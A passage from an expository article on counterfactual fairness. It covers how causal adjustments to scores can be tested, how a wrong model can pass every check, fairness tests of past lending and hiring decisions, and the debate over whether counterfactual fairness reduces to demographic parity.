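As the data set grew from 50 to 1,000 records, the typical error in the network's average prediction fell from 0.46 to 0.09. With 1,000 records, two methods that estimate a distribution over graphs had errors of 0.14 and 0.24. The less accurate one assigned 93% of the probability to two graphs with a missing arrow, neither of which could have produced the data. More records brought the network's predictions closer to the distribution in the table, but could not narrow that distribution.

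The probabilities come from the simulation, which treated all six orderings as equally likely. If a developer applied the same idea to the hiring example, the applicant would have a 50% chance of deserving 49.8 and a 50% chance of deserving 46.6. A developer who thought that test scores usually come before experience would simulate more models with that ordering and get different probabilities from the same files.

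Han and colleagues also tested the network on a case that violates its assumptions, a simulated production line with 104 hidden variables. For at least 98% of parts, the network correctly predicted whether they would have passed inspection under a different pressing force. No test in the paper involved a protected attribute, so these simulated factory results do not show that the network would be accurate when a hidden variable affects both group membership and test scores.

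## How a fitted adjustment can be tested

The employer can use its files to find some mistakes in the fitted equations, but it cannot check an individual adjusted score because no file records what a member would have scored as a non-member. Every test of an adjustment must therefore check something else that should be true if the causal model is right.

### Checks that the data allow

If the noise is independent of A, the residuals should have the same distribution in both groups. Least squares already makes each group's residuals average zero, so the analyst has to compare other features, such as spread or skew. The analyst can also compare predictions. Kusner and colleagues note in an appendix that if a person's record and group determine the noise exactly, a predictor built from that noise must give both groups the same distribution of scores, so the causal model is wrong if the distributions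 differ.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) ran both checks on the law school survey, dividing students into four groups by race and sex. They used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the students together and compares the groups' average ranks. The p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if all the groups had the same distribution.

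| Quantity tested | p-value |
|---|---|
| Hidden knowledge | 0.95 |
| Residual of college grades | 0.013 |
| Residual of entrance test | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Predictions from the two residuals | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The test rejects the model with additive noise but not the one with hidden knowledge. The rejection could be due to an interaction between race and sex that the equations leave out, or to residuals that are skewed differently in each group. Passing is weak evidence for a model, because the test mostly detects differences in the middle of a distribution. For example, two groups with standard deviations of 5 and 10 would pass once the analyst subtracted their means.

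Missing arrows are also testable. If the employer had left A → L out of the graph, the graph would imply that L is unrelated to A among people with the same test score. With 110 members, 1,100 non-members and a standard deviation of 2 for e_L, a regression of L on A and M would give A a coefficient of about −1 with a standard error of 0.2, so the employer would discover the mistake. The actual hiring graph implies no independences, so it cannot fail this check.

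A third check is whether the coefficients stay the same across samples, for example in files from different years. This check is weak when groups are small. If the employer split its file in half, the estimate of *a* from each half would have a standard error of 1.4, and the two estimates could easily differ by almost 4 points through sampling error alone. The check also misses biases that are the same in every sample. If diligence raises the coefficient on M from 0.5 to 0.6 in each year's file, the estimates will all be close to 0.6.

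### A wrong model that passes every check

Suppose that each person has two noise terms for the test, one for each group they could belong to:

M = 50 + e_0 for non-members

M = 46 + e_1 for members

Both terms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation within a person is 0.5. This could happen if the two groups attend schools that reward partly different abilities. The data contain only one of the two terms for each person.

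An employer who fits the original equation, M = 50 − 4A + e_M, finds nothing wrong. The residuals have the same distribution in both groups, every large sample gives a coefficient of −4, and the data satisfy every independence that the graph implies. Silva calls the difference between one shared noise term and a separate one for each group "undetectable by experiment".

The average adjustment of 4.6 points is still right, but the individual counterfactuals are wrong. The fitted model gives a member with a score of 48 a counterfactual score of 52. Such members would actually average 51 as non-members, with a standard deviation of 8.7. Across all members, the typical error in the counterfactual test score is 10 points. This causes a typical error of 6.5 points in the adjusted score, which is larger than the average adjustment.

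New measurements can sometimes help. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* suggests that an analyst could test whether the noise shifts a record in the same direction in every group, if the noise has a clear meaning and can be estimated. An example is the pain a patient feels, as opposed to the pain they report. This would be much harder for a test score, where the noise is a mixture of many abilities and accidents.

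### Testing past decisions for fairness

An analyst can also test whether an organisation's past decisions were counterfactually fair. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their conditions on the noise, a yes-or-no decision is fair if and only if it is independent of A among people who have the same record after mean-shifting or quantile-mapping. Quantile-mapping also requires that the distribution of each continuous variable have no gaps in any group, so that different records in a group stay different after processing.

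The proof relies on people with the same processed record having the same noise. A member who scored 48 and a non-member who scored 52 both have a residual of 2, and both get a processed score of 50.4 if 40% of the applicants are members. Under the conditions, how the employer treats each of them shows how it would have treated the other if that person had been in the other group, so a fair employer hires members and non-members with these scores at the same rate. An employer who hires everyone who scored above 50 fails the test because it hires only the non-member, even though the pass mark is the same for everyone.

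Chen and colleagues tried the test on simulated decisions by two lenders and a university, with 1,000 data sets for each setting. They used a statistical method that can detect any form of dependence, at the 5% significance level. The test rejected fair decisions about 5% of the time, as expected, and rejected unfair decisions more often as the unfairness or the sample grew. In the paper's simplest lending example, decisions are fair when race affects neither income nor approval. If the fair simulations were all of this kind, the 5% rate does not measure how often the test would wrongly reject fair decisions when race affects income in a way that violates the conditions.

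They then tested 203,656 loan applications to a lender that gives young professionals short-term credit based partly on data from their phones. The general test was too slow for so many records, so they fitted a logistic regression of approval on the processed record and the applicant's group. The p-value for the group was almost zero. The table gives the predicted approval rates for applicants with average processed records.

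| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Younger than 28 | 92.4% | 89.9% |
| Older than 28 | 94.8% | 94.6% |

With so many records, even a tiny gap would be statistically significant, so the size of the gaps matters more than the p-value. The largest gap, 4.9 percentage points, could partly reflect a nonlinear effect or interaction that the regression left out. The test also treats the whole effect of age and sex as unfair. If older applicants had longer work histories, the lender might defend part of the gap as legitimate, and this test could not separate that part from the rest.

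An unfair employer can also pass the test if the conditions are false. For example, an employer might hire everyone who scores above their own group's average. Among people with the same processed score, the decision does not depend on A, so the employer passes. But if the two noise terms have a correlation of 0.5, as in the example above, a third of the applicants would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

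### How papers score their own methods

Papers that propose a correction usually report how unfair the corrected predictions are, but measuring this requires counterfactuals that nobody has observed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of true counterfactuals makes methods in this field hard to validate. Researchers commonly use two substitutes for them.

One way to test a fitted adjustment is with semi-synthetic data. Researchers fit a generator to real data, simulate people from it, and use its equations to compute each person's actual and counterfactual records. Zhou and colleagues did this with the law school survey and withheld the counterfactuals from the methods they tested. Such a test can show how well a method performs with limited data and imperfect estimates, but its "true" counterfactuals depend on the generator's assumptions about the noise.

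In the hiring example, two generators could produce exactly the same files even if one uses a single noise term per person for the test and the other uses two terms with a correlation of 0.5. The table shows how far apart a person's predictions would be, on average, in the two worlds.

| Generator | Unadjusted prediction | Residual-only prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One noise term | 4.9 | 0 |
| Two noise terms | 6.6 | 5.2 |

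The correction removes all the unfairness with the first generator and about a fifth of it with the second. A paper that used only the first generator would report a perfect result, and the real data could not show that the second was more realistic.

The other substitute is to estimate counterfactuals from the real data, as *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* did for the 207 patients in the opioid trial, using the same rank-based procedure as the method it was evaluating. The paper lists this as a limitation and says that the accuracy of the reported unfairness depends on the quality of those estimates. It also ran a semi-synthetic test with a generator fitted to the trial. The table compares the shares of decisions that would change with a patient's ethnicity.

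| Decision rule | Real patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves ethnicity out | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Additive correction | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Quantile-mapping, each week separately | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Rank-based correction across weeks | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The rank-based correction across weeks was the fairest of the four methods on the real patients, but quantile-mapping each week separately was the fairest on the simulated ones. The paper says this is because there was little unfairness to remove, the same explanation it gives for sex in the real trial. The shared procedure may also have made the rank-based correction look better on the real data, but it cannot explain every difference between the two tests. For sex, the rank-based correction did worse on real patients than leaving the attribute out, but better on simulated ones.

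The same paper studied 1,565 American medical interns in a trial of weekly phone notifications. This time it estimated the counterfactuals for the metric from a separate part of the data, so the metric and the method no longer shared sampling errors, though both still relied on the assumption that people keep their ranks. The additive and rank-based corrections all scored 0.05 or 0.06, so the new method had no advantage. The method remained fairly robust in simulated data where more noise does not always mean a higher value. But each simulated person had the same noise in both groups, so the simulation did not test the problem in the hiring table above.

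Chen and colleagues used their own quantile-mapping to measure unfairness on real data. On the Adult data, their method scored 0.002 and their implementation of Kusner and colleagues' method scored 0.023. They also reported a measure with a weaker assumption, which compares each person's score with the average score of people in the other group whose ranks are within 5 percentage points, and takes the largest gap. By this measure, their method was less fair, scoring 0.77 against 0.72. They concluded that the Adult data probably violate their conditions. On the loan and COMPAS data, quantile-mapping was fairer by both measures.

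When the metric and the method share an assumption, the score can help detect programming errors and the effects of small samples, but it can't test the assumption. To learn more, a researcher has to score the method using counterfactuals generated under several different assumptions, as the second measure on the Adult data partly does.

### The dispute over demographic parity

If an analyst can only check the distributions of scores, it may seem simpler to require equal distributions from the start, which is demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that this is basically what counterfactual fairness requires anyway. Their argument has four steps:

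1. Hidden traits have no causes in the model, and in the usual models neither does A. The traits are therefore independent of A.
2. A counterfactually fair predictor gives a person the same distribution of predictions whichever value of A the analyst imposes. Averaged over everyone in a group, this means that the predictions have the same distribution in every group.
3. Conversely, take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. Define each person's hidden trait u as that predictor's output, and let a new predictor report u. Changing A does not change u, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.
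4. The two definitions are therefore basically equivalent.

Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity, but only when A is independent of the noise, the whole effect of A is unfair, and the predictor uses only the noise. A predictor may also use variables that A does not affect, and these can differ between the groups. In the earlier example, members were 25 percentage points more likely to be born in the poor region. A predictor that subtracts 2 points for being born there is counterfactually fair, because changing a person's group would not change their birthplace, but it gives members 0.5 points less on average than non-members. Path-specific fairness can also conflict with parity. If the employer accepts A → L, members' adjusted scores average 48.2 and non-members' average 48.5.

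His main objection is to the third step, which treats a calculated number as if it were a trait that the person would keep in the other group. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an employer hires the non-members who score above 50 and the members who score below 46. It hires half of each group, so the policy satisfies parity. Under the original hiring equations, every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. Yet the policy would count as fair under the proof, with u defined as "hired" or "not hired".

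Nilforoshan and colleagues had shown that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given. Rosenblatt and Witter reply that in their setting only the predictor is given, so they can choose the model. Their theorem is correct in the narrow sense that, for any predictor that satisfies parity, someone can invent a model in which it is counterfactually fair. But counterfactual fairness is a claim about what would have happened to real people, and Silva is right that an invented model gives no evidence for such a claim.

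He also gives a counterexample that does not involve an absurd policy. This adjustment subtracts the group's average from each test score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives both groups the same distribution. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the unknown correlation between the scores a person would get in the two groups. The member who scored 48 has a standardised score of 0.2. As a non-member, the same person would also get 0.2 if the correlation is 1, but if it is 0.5, their standardised score would average 0.1 and vary widely around that.

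The two definitions can still lead to the same predictor. An analyst who wants a linear combination of A and M that is independent of A will arrive at M + 4A, which equals 50 + e_M under the original equations. The calculation seems not to depend on causality, but Silva answers that the result is counterfactually fair because of the assumption of a single shared noise term, so parity implies counterfactual fairness only after the analyst has made a strong causal assumption.

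Rosenblatt and Witter also make a practical case for parity. On the law school data, standardising an ordinary regression's predictions within each group gave a typical error of 0.919, compared with 0.936 for the hidden knowledge model. The residual method had a lower error, 0.908, but its predictions had failed the test for equal distributions. Standardising also kept the order of people within each group, whereas the causal methods considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men. Silva replies that methods using different information from a noisy survey will rank people differently. That explanation seems incomplete for the residual method. With exact linear fits and the same coding of race and sex throughout, the weights on the residuals equal those in the full regression, so the order within a group should be the same. The reordering probably came from how Rosenblatt and Witter fitted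 the regressions.

In the hiring example, the employer can calculate the residual-only score without the causal model. The applicant's unadjusted prediction is 45.2, the average for members is 43.6, and the average for everyone is 46.54. Replacing the members' average with the overall one gives 45.2 − 43.6 + 46.54 = 48.14, which is the residual-only score. If the employer considers the whole effect of A unfair and A has no causes, it can equalise the group averages without a causal graph. It would still need the assumption about individual noise to claim that the score is fair to this applicant.

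The employer needs a causal model if A shares a cause with the other variables, such as being born in the poor region, because equalising the averages would then also compensate members for that cause. The employer also needs one to accept some routes and reject others, since group averages alone cannot separate the supervisors' markdown from the choice of trade. This division into routes is the part of the model that is hardest to check against the data, as reversing the arrow between M and L showed.
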